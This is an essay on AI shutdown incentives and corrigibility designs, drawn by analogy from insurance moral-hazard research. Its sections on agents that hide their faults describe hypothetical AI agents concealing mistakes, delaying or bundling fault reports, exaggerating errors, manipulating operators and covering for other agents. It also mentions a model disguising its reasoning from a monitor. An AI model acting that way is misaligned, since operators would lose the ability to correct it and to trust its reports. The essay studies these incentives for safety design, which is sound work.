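A larger case of over-insurance began in 1968, when Congress authorised Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans for owners who could not get private cover. Private insurers had been withdrawing from poor neighbourhoods in American cities. Twenty-six states had a FAIR plan by 1970. *The Bronx Is Burning* (Ellen, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to the housing.

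The plans could not use a building's neighbourhood as a reason to refuse it. In Illinois, they turned down only 1% of applicants. The insurers in a state typically shared the losses, so no single company had much reason to press for careful checks. Many plans also paid the replacement cost minus depreciation, which in a declining area was often more than the building would sell for. The *Chicago Tribune* reported in 1973 that slumlords sometimes insured buildings for 20 to 30 times what they had paid for them.

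Ellen and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model of a landlord. The landlord keeps a building operating as long as the rent, after routine maintenance, covers fixed costs such as taxes and the mortgage. The building is worth the profits she still expects from it, with later profits counting for less. As the building ages, its rent and value fall. Once an insurance payout exceeds the remaining value, she profits most by giving up the building at once.

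Suppose an owner can insure each of two buildings for $60,000. She will look after one that still has $90,000 of profit to come, but if the other has only $20,000 to come, she would rather have the payout. The same payout can therefore be too small for one building and too large for another, or right for a building this year and too large in five years.

Nobody kept systematic records of which buildings the plans covered, and owners who joined probably differed from those who didn't. Ellen and colleagues instead used old city directories to find neighbourhoods that private insurers had moved away from between 1940 and 1967, since owners there were the likeliest to need a FAIR plan. They then made three comparisons across 26 cities:

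1. They measured how the housing in these neighbourhoods changed after 1968.
2. They subtracted the change in other neighbourhoods of the same cities, to remove anything that affected whole cities.
3. They subtracted the same difference in states without early FAIR plans, to remove anything that usually happens where insurers have left.

The remaining effect was a loss of 313 homes built before 1940 per census tract (a small area used for counting the population), or 29.8% of the average number in 1950. The losses were concentrated in rental buildings and blocks of flats, with little effect on owner-occupied homes. Ellen and colleagues found no effect when they repeated the analysis with law firms instead of insurers, so a general flight of businesses is unlikely to explain the result.

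They also compared building fires in 43 cities. After 1968, cities in states with early FAIR plans had 32% more fires than expected from their own earlier trends and from the other cities. The increase seems to have faded after reforms in 1980 reduced over-insurance, but the estimate for the later years is too imprecise to distinguish a complete recovery from none.

The figures include accidents and neglect, so none of this proves that landlords lit the fires. A government inquiry in 1978 found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson, and other writers have blamed cuts to fire services. But the housing result doesn't depend on arson, because a landlord who would be glad to lose a building can stop repairing it. An agent whose payout for being shut down exceeds its loss might similarly get itself shut down without touching the button, by leaving its mistakes for the operators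 to find.

### Why valued policies did not bring more fires

Over-insurance doesn't always lead to more fires. Eighteen states have "valued policy" laws, which require insurers to pay the full amount of the policy when a fire completely destroys a home. If an owner insures a $50,000 house for $100,000 and it burns down, she gets $100,000 in these states and $50,000 elsewhere. Insurers have opposed the laws since the 1870s, arguing that they encourage arson.

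Molk tested that fear in *Playing with Fire?* (2018), using 4.1 million claims from 2002 to 2011. He knew each claim's state, date and cause, such as fire, burglary or vandalism. If valued policies encouraged arson, fires should have made up a larger share of claims in states with valued-policy laws. Their share was smaller, and the odds that a claim was for a fire were 83% to 84% of the odds in comparable states without such a law.

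Molk's second test used Louisiana, where the Supreme Court unexpectedly decided in May 2008 that the state's law applied only to policies sold as fire insurance, which modern homeowners' policies had largely replaced. Most owners could no longer profit from a total loss, yet the odds that a claim was for a fire rose by between 23% and 55%, depending on which other states Molk used for comparison.

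One of Molk's two explanations is that owners don't know about these laws and act on what they believe they will be paid. Many people assume that insurers pay according to house prices, and Molk found that fires made up a larger share of claims after prices had fallen. But this link appears in only two of his four main models, and it disappears when he allows each region or state to change in its own way from year to year.

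The other explanation is that insurers become more careful about whom they insure and for how much. An insurer that must pay the full amount has a good reason not to write a $100,000 policy on a $50,000 house. This screening is the better explanation because it can explain why states with the law had fewer fires. If owners just didn't know about the law, they would behave the same with or without it, and the two groups of states should have similar fire rates. Screening also helps explain why the FAIR plans turned out so differently, since their rules prevented insurers from refusing many risky buildings.

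Molk's figures have several limitations. They measure fires as a share of claims, so a wave of burglaries would make fires look rarer. They include every fire and even smoke damage, while the laws apply only when a fire destroys the whole home. Louisiana is also only one state, and its law changed during a recession, though Molk adjusts for unemployment and house prices. The study gives good reason to doubt that valued policies cause much arson, but it doesn't show that owners who know they are over-insured will ignore it.

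A homeowner may never read her insurance policy, but a capable AI agent that maximises expected utility takes its payout into account in every plan it makes. The designer therefore can't rely on it to overlook a mistake in the agent's favour.

### A payout that goes out of date

The warehouse agent's fixed payout went out of date when the business won or lost customers. On a task with an end, the loss from shutdown shrinks predictably, like the value of a car. Suppose an agent has 1,000 invoices to process and gets one unit of utility for each, and the designer fixes the payout for shutdown at 500. At first the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, but once fewer than 500 invoices are left, it has a reason to get the button pressed.

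With open-ended work, the drift may go the other way, as the agent gains skill, money or customers and has more to lose from a shutdown. This is more worrying, because the agent's reason and ability to resist grow together.

The correction term avoids this drift in theory, but its formula depends on what the agent expects from continuing to run. If the designer can't read those expectations and has to ask the agent, an agent that gains from a bigger payout has a reason to exaggerate them, as a policyholder does when reporting a loss.

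The car theft studies also suggest how to check whether an agent is responding to its payout. A developer could run many copies in a simulated workplace, with a payout that starts too low for some and too high for others. If shutdowns clustered when the payout exceeded the value of the remaining work, the payout would be the likely cause. Short pauses with no payout could serve as the equivalent of partial thefts. A careless agent would trigger more pauses and more shutdowns, while an agent seeking the payout would trigger more shutdowns but not more pauses.

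### Leaving part of the loss with the policyholder

Insurers often deliberately pay less than the full loss so that policyholders still want to avoid losses. The simplest method is a deductible, often a few hundred dollars. With coinsurance, the policyholder pays a percentage of the loss instead, so a 20% share of a $3,000 repair would be $600. A no-claims discount lowers next year's premium if the policyholder makes no claims this year. Many car insurers combine these discounts with surcharges for drivers who do claim, which is called a bonus–malus system.

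Molk points out that a deductible of $500 or $1,000 is tiny compared with the loss of a house, so it only encourages owners to prevent small losses. A discount encourages care only if people know about it, and many homeowners seem unaware that a claim can raise their premium.

Still, there is evidence that people take more care when they have more to lose. Ellen and colleagues cite a study by Weisburd of car insurance in Israel, in which each extra $100 of cover led to 1.7% more accidents. In 1992, Quebec's public insurer began basing premiums on the demerit points drivers receive for traffic offences, and Dionne reports that offences fell by 15%. This is stronger evidence than a fall in claims would be, because drivers can choose whether to report a dent but not whether to report a speeding ticket.

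Other results are mixed. In French data from 1995 to 1997, Dionne and his colleagues found strong evidence of moral hazard among drivers with less than 15 years' experience, but none among those with more. An earlier study by other economists had found no evidence of moral hazard in French claims.

Most of this research has to account for people choosing their own insurance. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment avoided the problem by assigning families to health plans at random, so those who expected to be ill couldn't pick the most generous plan. People used more medical care when insurance paid for more of it, but they responded much less to price than people in studies who had chosen their own plans. So some of what looks like a reaction to insurance comes from differences between people who choose more cover and people who choose less. The same could be true wherever researchers can't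 assign cover at random.

Dionne adds that using more medical care isn't necessarily moral hazard, because people buy more of most things when the price falls. He and St-Michel found a way to separate the two when Quebec increased its payments to injured workers. Workers then stayed off work longer, but the increase came mainly from those with injuries that doctors find hard to diagnose, which makes their claims hard to verify. If people had simply wanted more time off because it cost them less income, those with easily checked injuries would have stayed off longer too.

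### Claims that people delay, bundle and inflate

A policyholder who has to bear part of a loss can try to prevent the loss, but she can also try to shift her part back to the insurer. Dionne describes a 2001 study in which he and Gagné compared Quebec drivers with $500 deductibles to drivers with $250 deductibles. When an accident had no witnesses outside the car, the drivers with the higher deductible reported losses 24.6% to 31.8% larger. That came to between $628 and $812, much more than the $250 difference between the deductibles, so drivers who exaggerated were apparently trying to make a profit as well as recover their deductible.

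A higher deductible would raise the average claim even if everyone were honest, because drivers don't claim for damage that costs less than the deductible. Dionne and Gagné corrected for this, and they also found that the deductible had no significant effect on claim size when witnesses were more likely. That makes it hard to argue that drivers with higher deductibles just had worse accidents, since people don't choose a deductible based on whether they expect a crash to have witnesses.

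In principle, an insurer could prevent exaggeration by checking every claim. But if policyholders knew this and all reported honestly, the checks would find nothing, and the insurer would save money by ending them. Policyholders who expect that have no reason to be honest. Insurers also often miss fraud in the claims they do check. In research that Dionne cites, they detected only a third of it.

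A discount gives people a reason to change the timing of claims as well as their size. *Collusion Between Retailers and Customers* (2026) examines how Taiwanese drivers do this. Their premiums depend on how many claims they make, regardless of how large the claims are, and many contracts charge a separate deductible for each one. Suppose a driver scrapes her car in March and again in August, and each repair costs $300. If she makes two claims, each with a $100 deductible, she receives $400 and has two claims on her record. If she waits and presents the damage as a single accident, she receives $500 and has only one claim on her record.

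Claims in Taiwan bunch in the last months of the policy year. One possible reason is that drivers delay their claims. Another is that some drivers who have had no accidents invent a small one before the policy ends, to get back some of their premium. The study uses cost to distinguish the two, since an invented scrape should be cheap and a delayed claim that combines several repairs should be expensive. So if drivers are delaying claims, the cost of first claims should rise in the last month relative to claims in general.

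The study finds strong evidence of delayed and inflated claims in 2010 among drivers who had bought insurance through agents owned by car dealers. These dealers also had repair shops, so they could help customers disguise two accidents as one. The insurer was reluctant to punish the dealers because they could take their customers to another insurer. One of the two insurers in the study sold about 37% of its policies through such agents in 2010, and the other sold none.

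By 2018, the first insurer had reduced that share to about 20%, and the dealers no longer took part in the manipulation. Every policy of the types open to this fraud now had a deductible, which suggests the insurer made progress by weakening the dealers rather than by removing the drivers' reason to cheat. But this compares one company with itself eight years earlier, so other changes may explain the drop.

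The study's model also explains why a higher deductible, which insurers use to encourage care, can lead to more fraud. Drivers decide how often to manipulate a claim, and the insurer decides how often to check. A higher deductible increases what drivers gain by combining two accidents and gives the insurer less reason to check. Fraud therefore has to become more common before checking is worth the expense.

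### Agents that hide their faults

If shutdown leaves the agent with a small loss, the agent has a reason to keep anyone from pressing the button. It might respond by working more carefully, as a shutdown designer might hope, but it could also hide its mistakes.

Suppose the warehouse agent discovers that it has sent 300 orders to the wrong addresses. If it tells its operators, there is a 40% chance that they will shut it down, and its payout would be 20 less than what it loses from the shutdown. Reporting the mistake therefore leaves it 8 worse off on average (40% of 20). If hiding the mistake, perhaps by altering a few delivery records, would leave it less than 8 worse off, the agent does better to hide it. If the payout matched the loss, the agent would gain nothing by hiding the mistake to avoid a shutdown.

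The insurance research suggests subtler ways to conceal a fault. Like the Taiwanese drivers, the agent could delay its report until the end of a profitable job, or combine ten separate failures into one that looks like bad luck. It could do either without making a false statement about any single order. The operators would still get a report, but it would come too late for stopping the agent to help, or be too vague to show that the agent keeps making the same mistake.

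If the payout is larger than the loss, the agent has an incentive to get itself shut down. It could exaggerate a harmless error, as Quebec drivers exaggerated their repairs, or leave a real one uncorrected until somebody noticed. So operators can't treat a frank confession as proof of good design. They would need to know whether the agent also reports faults when a report makes a shutdown less likely, such as a fault in the alarm that has just prompted them to begin one.

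Developers could still penalise bad work, provided they keep the penalty separate from the shutdown. The penalty for a wrong delivery could depend on customer complaints and stay the same whether or not anyone switches off the agent. Quebec similarly used traffic offences, which drivers could not choose to leave unreported. Such a penalty works only if the agent can't intercept the complaints. A penalty based on the agent's own reports would again give it a reason to hide mistakes, even if it were perfectly indifferent to being shut down.

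Developers should also be careful about who passes on the reports. A second AI agent that summarises the first one's work and relies on that agent to complete its own tasks is in much the same position as a car dealer who sells the insurance policy and repairs the car. The second agent would lose by exposing the first, and it is better able than the operators to make two incidents look like one.

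## Can the payout be refused when the agent caused the event?

Insurers refuse to pay for losses that the policyholder caused on purpose. Shutdown designers need a similar rule. The correction term is a payout meant to make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button, but it can reward the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad luck. Refusing the payout afterwards requires proof of what the agent did, and it has no effect on an agent that prevents the button from being pressed. Designs that stop the agent from counting anything it would gain by influencing the button are more promising, but they are limited by how well the designer knows the ways the agent could influence it.

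### How insurers exclude causes

Most insurance covers only accidents. A typical American liability policy also excludes any injury or damage that the policyholder expected or intended. The insurer pays when a driver glances at her phone and hits a parked car, but not when she rams it on purpose. She is at fault in both cases, but people buy insurance in large part to cover their own carelessness.

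A man who murders his wife can't collect on her life insurance. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 1886 and compared such a killer to an owner who burns down his own building. The insurer usually still has to pay someone else, such as the couple's children, unless the killer took out the policy with the murder in mind. (Suicide has its own rule, which depends on the age of the policy.) The equivalent of the murder rule when an agent causes its own shutdown would be to shut it down as usual but withhold the payout.

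Exclusions are harder to apply when several causes combine. In 1915 a German submarine torpedoed the steamship *Ikaria* near Le Havre. The ship reached the harbour, but a gale knocked it against the quay, the port authorities made it move, and it sank at its new berth. Its insurance covered the dangers of the sea but not acts of war. Britain's House of Lords decided in 1918 that the insurer didn't have to pay, because the torpedo was the proximate cause, meaning the dominant one, even though the gale came later.

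Courts don't all use this test. Some have made insurers pay whenever a covered cause contributed substantially to the loss. Many American property insurers have responded with clauses that let them refuse payment if an excluded cause, such as a flood, contributed at all.

Either approach would be awkward to apply to shutdown. Suppose an agent sends its operators an alarming report about a real but minor fault, and they shut the agent down. The fault, the report and the operators' decision all contributed. Counting only the last cause would attribute every shutdown to the operators, while counting any contribution by the agent would attribute nearly all of them to the agent, since operators decide whether to press the button by watching what the agent does.

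The designer could instead penalise particular kinds of influence. Soares and colleagues consider adding penalties for deception and manipulation to an agent's utility function. They object that the agent would still have an incentive to get the same result, so it would search for unusual ways to influence its programmers that don't meet the definition of deception. They consider the search itself dangerous, even if the programmers expect it to fail. Financiers have searched in a similar way in the market for credit default swaps.

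### Hovnanian's deliberate default

A credit default swap pays its buyer if a named company defaults on its debts. The buyer pays regular premiums to the seller and need not have lent the company anything. After a default, the seller pays the difference between the face value of the company's debt and the market price of its cheapest eligible debt. Under the standard contract in 2017, missing a payment of just over $1 million could count as a default.

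The American housebuilder Hovnanian needed to refinance debt that was due in 2019. The investment firm GSO Capital Partners held swaps on Hovnanian, so it would profit from a default. In spring 2018 the law firm Kramer Levin described the deal they made:

1. GSO provided financing on favourable terms, including a $132.5 million loan at 5% interest.
2. A Hovnanian subsidiary bought $26 million of the company's existing notes.
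3. Hovnanian promised not to pay the subsidiary the $1.04 million of interest due on those notes in May 2018.
4. Hovnanian issued new notes that paid only 5% and ran until 2040, so they would trade well below their face value.

The missed payment would be large enough to trigger the swaps but too small to let other lenders demand their money early. Hovnanian's own subsidiary would be the only unpaid creditor. The new notes would also increase the payout. In April 2018 they traded at about 42 cents on the dollar, while the next cheapest debt traded at about 82. At those prices, a swap on $100 of debt would pay $58 instead of $18.

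Solus, a fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued. In January 2018 a judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, partly because Solus could still seek damages. Kramer Levin expected Solus to have trouble proving manipulation, since Hovnanian had disclosed the terms. GSO's expert argued that sellers could estimate the risk of such deals and charge for it. The parties then settled, and Hovnanian no longer had to withhold the interest. No default occurred, according to Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020).

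In 2019 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade group that writes the standard contract, added a credit deterioration requirement. A missed payment now counts only if it results from, or results in, "a deterioration in the creditworthiness or financial condition" of the company. The change took effect in January 2020 for swaps on companies but not on governments, and more than 1,300 parties agreed to apply it to their existing contracts. Another change makes it harder to raise the payout by issuing a heavily discounted bond.

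The new rule makes payouts less certain. The industry committees that rule on defaults used to check little more than whether a company had missed a large enough payment. Now they must also judge why it missed the payment or what happened as a result. ISDA's guidance lists some warning signs, such as a missed payment that affects only the company's own affiliates, but the list isn't complete. The loan-market trade group LSTA (2019) noted that the proposal left much to the committees' discretion. An honest buyer therefore runs some risk that a committee will misjudge a real default. LSTA also reported an argument in defence of the old practice, that these deals help struggling companies get financing.

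The requirement can be met no matter who caused the default. A swap holder who drives a company into financial trouble can still collect, because the trouble is real. A designer who rewarded an agent only for shutdowns prompted by real faults would have the same problem, because the agent could get the reward by doing real damage.

The change also doesn't stop a swap seller from preventing a default. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had represented an investor opposed to the Hovnanian deal, gives an example in *ISDA's Proposed Rules Aimed At Manufactured Defaults* (2019). Sellers of swaps on the retailer RadioShack financed a rescue that kept it going until their swaps expired in December 2014, so they never had to pay. Quinn Emanuel points out that this is harder to fix by amending the contract, because no default happens. Likewise, if an agent talks its operators out of pressing the shutdown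 button, there is no claim to refuse. To cover both causing and preventing shutdown, an exclusion has to affect how the agent values its plans before it acts.

### The coin and the arm

The correction term was supposed to do this, but Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to show how it fails. Their agent gets 10 units of utility if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the coin, or build a small mechanical arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

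If the agent watches, nobody presses the button, and the agent expects 5. If it builds the arm, the button is pressed whenever the coin lands tails. The correction term then gives the agent what it would have expected without a press. That amount is 10, because with the arm in place the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads.

| Coin | Chance | Utility if the agent watches | Utility if the agent builds the arm |
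|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 50% | 0 | 10, after a press |
| Average | | 5 | 10 |

The arm doubles the agent's expected utility without affecting the coin. This is like an insurer valuing every burned shop at the average price of the owner's surviving shops. An owner with one shop worth $100,000 and another worth nothing could burn the worthless one and collect $100,000.

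The arm doesn't contradict the earlier proof that the agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. The proof measures normal utility assuming that nobody presses the button, and the arm increases utility by that measure.

The same flaw encourages reckless gambles. Suppose the warehouse agent has a safe plan worth 100 and a risky plan with a 10% chance of being worth 300 and a 90% chance of being worth nothing. The risky plan is worth only 30 on average. But if the agent makes sure someone presses the button whenever the plan fails, every run without a press is a success, so the agent values the plan at 300.

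The agent has the opposite incentive when shutdown follows good luck. If an existing arm presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails, so the agent expects 0. Removing the arm brings its expectation back to 5, which gives the agent a reason to remove it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent would similarly have a reason to change its operators if they tended to shut it down after news it considers very good.

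The mistake is to treat evidence as a cause. Once the agent has built the arm, an unpressed button is a sign that the coin landed heads, but keeping the button unpressed wouldn't make the coin land heads. A patient makes the same mistake if he avoids doctors because people who rarely see one tend to be healthier. The philosopher David Lewis criticised this way of deciding in 1981 as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead ask what would happen if the button were pressed or left alone, without considering what that reveals about the coin, but they leave the details to later work.

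### Paying for what the press took away

Suppose an engineer disconnects the button before the toss. The coin is still equally likely to land either way, so the agent expects 5 with or without the arm. Paying the agent 5 after any press would not stop it from building the arm, because with the arm it would get 10 on heads and 5 on tails, for an average of 7.5.

The payout has to reflect how the coin landed. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculate a payout of this kind from everything the agent has observed by the time its goal changes. After tails, the agent has nothing left to gain, so it gets nothing for a press, and the arm is worthless to it. Similarly, a loss adjuster values a building as it stood just before the fire. But the agent still plans as though no press will come, so it would order fish that will rot if someone shuts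 it down.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider rewards that depend on an event the agent can influence, which they call riggable. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. It gets a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each drink it serves to someone without one. It also loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human, who checks one customer in a hundred, finds a mistake. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and the robot can judge this correctly by eye two times in three.

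The robot's expected reward is about 0.5 points per customer if it gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. It causes the event that entitles it to a reward, as an arsonist does by burning down a building he has insured.

One solution is to base the drinks reward on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked identification. That depends only on the customer's age, so the robot gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands. For shutdown, the reward would depend on whether the operators would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default routine. But then a real press would count only if the default routine would also have led to one. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method doesn't work when people need actual control over the agent.

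In their alternative, the robot's drinks reward counts only customers whom the human has randomly checked. The robot usually can't tell which customers these are and can't influence the choice, so it does best to treat every customer honestly. For a shutdown button, the designer would need two rare random events, one that always leads to a press and one that always prevents it, whatever the agent does. Only runs with one of these events would count towards the agent's reward. When people press the button, the agent can rule out the event that prevents a press. The only remaining case that counts is one in which it should shut down, so it does. The design resembles the quantum measurement in Armstrong's story of the guard with the detonator. It fails if the agent can interfere with the random events.

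### Treating the press as given

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised a more direct approach, based on an idea by Chris Olah. The agent chooses its plan as though its choice had no effect on the button. *Human Control* calls a version of this causal indifference. The agent imagines one world in which something outside its control presses the button and another in which something outside its control keeps it unpressed. It then picks the plan with the highest total of

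E[*U_N*; button set to unpressed] + E[*U_S*; button set to pressed].

As before, *U_N* rewards normal work and *U_S* rewards shutting down. The coin is fair in both worlds, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. Unlike the correction term, this formula also gives the agent a reason to prepare for a press. *Human Control* finds that causally indifferent agents avoid creating other agents that won't shut down, because such agents would lower the second term.

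But the agent weights the two worlds equally however likely a press is. Suppose ordering a truckload of fish is worth 60 if the agent keeps running, and *U_S* assigns a loss of 40 to the spoiled fish if the agent shuts down. The order gains 20 overall, so the agent places it even if its operators have announced they will press the button at noon. The designer could choose different weights, but they would have to stay fixed when the agent finds new evidence that a press is coming. If the weights followed the real probability of a press, the agent could again gain by changing that probability.

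Taylor bases the weights on the chance of a press that the agent's own behaviour produces, rather than fixing them in advance, but the agent chooses as though it couldn't affect that chance. In one example, the agent gets one point per paperclip if nobody presses its button, and 10 points for having shut down immediately if somebody does. Making 10 paperclips leads to a press, and shutting down immediately doesn't. An agent that plans to make paperclips therefore expects a press and would rather shut down, but once it plans to shut down, it expects no press and would rather make paperclips. The only stable solution is to choose between the two at random, with equal chances. This agent never presses or destroys its button, but half the time it shuts down without being asked.

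### Cutting a path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise these methods using diagrams in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. For a shutdown button, the chain might go from the agent's action to its operators' beliefs, then to whether they press the button, and then to how much work the agent completes.

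A path-specific objective excludes value that reaches the agent through causal chains the designer has chosen. To score an action, the designer first works out what would happen to the protected part of the world, here the button, under some default action. The agent then gets credit for the action's other effects, calculated as if the button behaved that way.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective scores its options as if the person stays where he is, so it gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long way.

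If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent takes the short path. In a version where the agent acts at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushes the person in by mistake and then takes that path, and its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. The agent can benefit from an accident, even one it caused, but has no reason to arrange one. Liability insurance makes a similar distinction, generally covering carelessness but not intentional harm.

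The result depends on the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting it by simulating a policy that people trust, using a rule for how things normally change, or assuming that nothing changes. Each could mislead the warehouse agent. If the default is that the agent does nothing, the operators might switch it off by ten o'clock, so it would plan for a short morning. If the default is that the button stays unpressed, the agent again ignores the chance of shutdown. Simulating an honest, competent agent would give a better estimate, but a designer who could specify such an agent would already have solved much of the problem.

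The calculation is also hard to check. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't measure these effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent's action had taken effect through some paths but not others. Designers can instead compute the effects in a simulation or estimate them by making further assumptions.

### Who draws the diagram?

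An agent with no incentive to influence something can still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles to users, whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows them. Removing the system's incentive to change those tastes slowed the shift with little loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations changed users' tastes somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more. The method is therefore safe only when unintended influence is mostly harmless. An agent that gives its operators months of smooth service may make them less watchful, even if it gains nothing from this.

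The agent may also gain from the influence in a way unrelated to the button. *Human Control* describes a person who is equally likely to want an AI shut down or kept running. Manipulating the person earns the AI a little extra reward and sometimes stops the person from asking for shutdown. Both an AI with the correction term and a causally indifferent AI manipulate the person, who ends up worse off on average than if the AI had shut down. Similarly, a chatbot that flatters its users to keep them talking may discourage them from switching it off, even if it is indifferent to being switched off.

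*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows what can go wrong when the diagram leaves something out. In its example, an algorithm in a mobile game chooses opponents for new players. Two swords work equally well, but one is flashier and more expensive. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword tends to overvalue it and buy one. The designer tries to stop the algorithm from exploiting this by crediting it only with purchases the player would have made with her original opinion of the swords.

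But the player also learns about the game from the match, and it's unclear whether "everything else being equal" means the designer should hold that knowledge fixed as well. If knowledge and opinions tend to change together, the algorithm may get credit for one while changing the other. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong says that an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the thing the designer meant to protect. Defenders of the method reply that it was only meant to show which things an agent has a reason to control, and they agree that it doesn't rule out side effects.

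The designer could add each overlooked path to the diagram and cut it too. But one commenter points out that every cut leaves the algorithm less able to pursue its goal, and that choosing opponents at random would eventually be simpler. Similarly, an insurance policy with enough exclusions no longer covers anything worth insuring.

A shutdown button is easier to protect than a player's opinions, because every way of manipulating it, including lies, threats and broken wires, works by changing whether it is pressed. A designer who cuts the causal chain at the press doesn't need to list these methods separately. The designer is most likely to miss other ways of stopping the agent, such as cancelling its budget, revoking its passwords or replacing it with a newer model. An agent that is indifferent to its button may still try to prevent all of these.

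The cut also treats honest and dishonest influence alike, because a truthful report of a fault and a lie about one both affect whether the button is pressed by changing what the operators believe. An agent that ignores this path has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to report a real fault. *Human Control* lists the failure to inform people properly as a remaining weakness of causal indifference. Thorstad wants agents to be free to encourage a shutdown that would prevent a catastrophe, but would have to give them some other reason to do so.

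The designer might try to exclude only harmful influence. But *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent can make people less likely to override it without harming anyone. For example, it might become so useful that nobody wants to switch it off.

### Fewer paths to draw

Some designs reduce the need for a complete diagram. *MONA* (2025) rewards an agent for each step's immediate result and for an overseer's approval of that step, and ignores what happens later. The paper proves that such an agent has no reason to control later states, while an ordinary agent trained by trial and error has a reason to control all of them. An agent trained this way would gain nothing by preventing a press several steps ahead, but it could still gain by misleading the overseer into approving its current step.

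*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) addresses the risk that an agent may find ways of avoiding shutdown that its designers have missed. The design lets the agent refuse any shutdown request without penalty, so using resources to prevent requests would be wasteful. It scores each action by the reward the agent would receive if it refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

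Suppose an agent scores 10 for reaching a target, faces a 50% chance of a shutdown request on the way, and could disable the request signal by taking a detour that lowers its score by 1. Normally it would score 10 by going straight to the target and refusing any request, 9 by taking the detour, and only 5 on average by going straight and accepting. Under the new scoring, going straight is worth 10 and the detour 9, plus the bonus if the agent accepts requests. Its best choice is to go straight to the target and shut down if asked.

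This also removes the reason to build the arm in the coin example, because an agent that refused to shut down after tails would still get nothing. Hudson reports that the method worked in simple grid worlds. Adding it to a language model's instructions greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down.

The design has drawbacks of its own. The agent scores its plans as though it will never stop, so it still orders the fish. It can also refuse shutdown, and only a small bonus keeps it from doing so. If the agent can prevent shutdown requests without giving anything up, preventing them scores the same as leaving them alone, so Hudson advises designers to make sure that the agent always has to give something up to interfere with the request system.

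## Do waiting periods stop those who want the event?

An exclusion works only if somebody can prove who caused the event. Life insurers use a simpler, time-based rule for suicide. They typically only refund the premiums if it happens in the first one to three years of a policy, and pay in full after that. The rule probably discourages some people from buying insurance with a claim already in mind, and others may recover before the period ends. An AI agent that wanted to be shut down would keep wanting it, so a waiting period would mostly just delay its attempt.

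### Why life insurers wait and then pay

The North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Standard Policy Provisions and Optional Riders* describes the usual American rule. If the insured person dies by suicide in the first two years of the policy, the family gets back only the premiums. Gen Re, a company that insures other insurers, reports suicide exclusions of one to three years in most countries.

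Munich Re's *Suicide* says the clause protects insurers against people who buy a policy intending to end their lives. An insurer can rarely prove what someone intended years ago, so the clause relies on the age of the policy instead.

Insurers could refuse to pay for suicide however long ago the policy was bought, and in Belgium and Greece they did until the 1990s. But a family that has lost a parent's income needs the money whatever the cause of death, and many people who die by suicide years after buying a policy presumably were not planning it when they bought the policy. Justice Holmes, writing for the US Supreme Court in 1920, added that a time limit on such refusals lets families rely on the money without a dispute over anything except the death itself.

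### What the claims show

A waiting period could deter some suicides among insured people, delay others until the period ends, or change who buys insurance. Financial motives are at most one influence among many. RGA's *Suicide Facts and Prevention* (2016) cites studies in which more than 90% of people who died by suicide had an underlying mental illness.

RGA, another reinsurer, reports that suicides among Americans with life insurance rise sharply as soon as the exclusion ends. The rise is largest in the first month, and the rate remains higher afterwards. The timing suggests that some people delay suicide until they are covered, because people's health and circumstances don't usually change on the second anniversary of a policy.

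But part of the rise may come from how insurers measure it. Munich Re's *Analysis of General and Insured Population Suicides in the U.S* also finds a dramatic increase after the exclusion, and explains that its figures reflect the amounts paid. If an insurer refunds $1,000 for a death in the second year and pays $500,000 for one in the third, the third-year total is 500 times as large for the same number of deaths. The rate may also stay higher later because policyholders age and the health checks they passed when they bought the policy go out of date.

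*Suicide and Life Insurance* (Chen, Choi and Sawada, 2008) cites a study by Tseng in which the suicide rate among insured Americans quadrupled after the exclusion period ended. Even so, the rate in the general population was two to three times as high as among the insured. Munich Re puts the ratio at 2.3 after adjusting for age and sex, and people in the richest counties still had about twice the rate of insured people. So life insurance doesn't generally attract people at unusually high risk, though it may attract a few.

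These figures don't show how many deaths the exclusion prevents. To find out, researchers would need reliable records of the causes of death and would have to know how many of the deaths missing from the first two years happen later. Gen Re describes American data in which accidental deaths are more common during the exclusion period, perhaps because some suicides are recorded as accidents. Australia, where the exclusion lasts 13 months, shows no such pattern.

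*A study on the effect of exclusion period on the suicidal risk* (Yip and Chen, 2014) examined claims for 1,243 deaths at a large insurer in Hong Kong, 106 of them suicides. The insurer excluded suicide for the first 12 months of a policy, and the risk was higher after that. But suicide claims were most concentrated nearly three years into the policy, and half of them came after more than five years. If most of these people had been waiting for the exclusion to end, the peak should have come much sooner. Waiting out the exclusion may explain some of the deaths, but probably not most.

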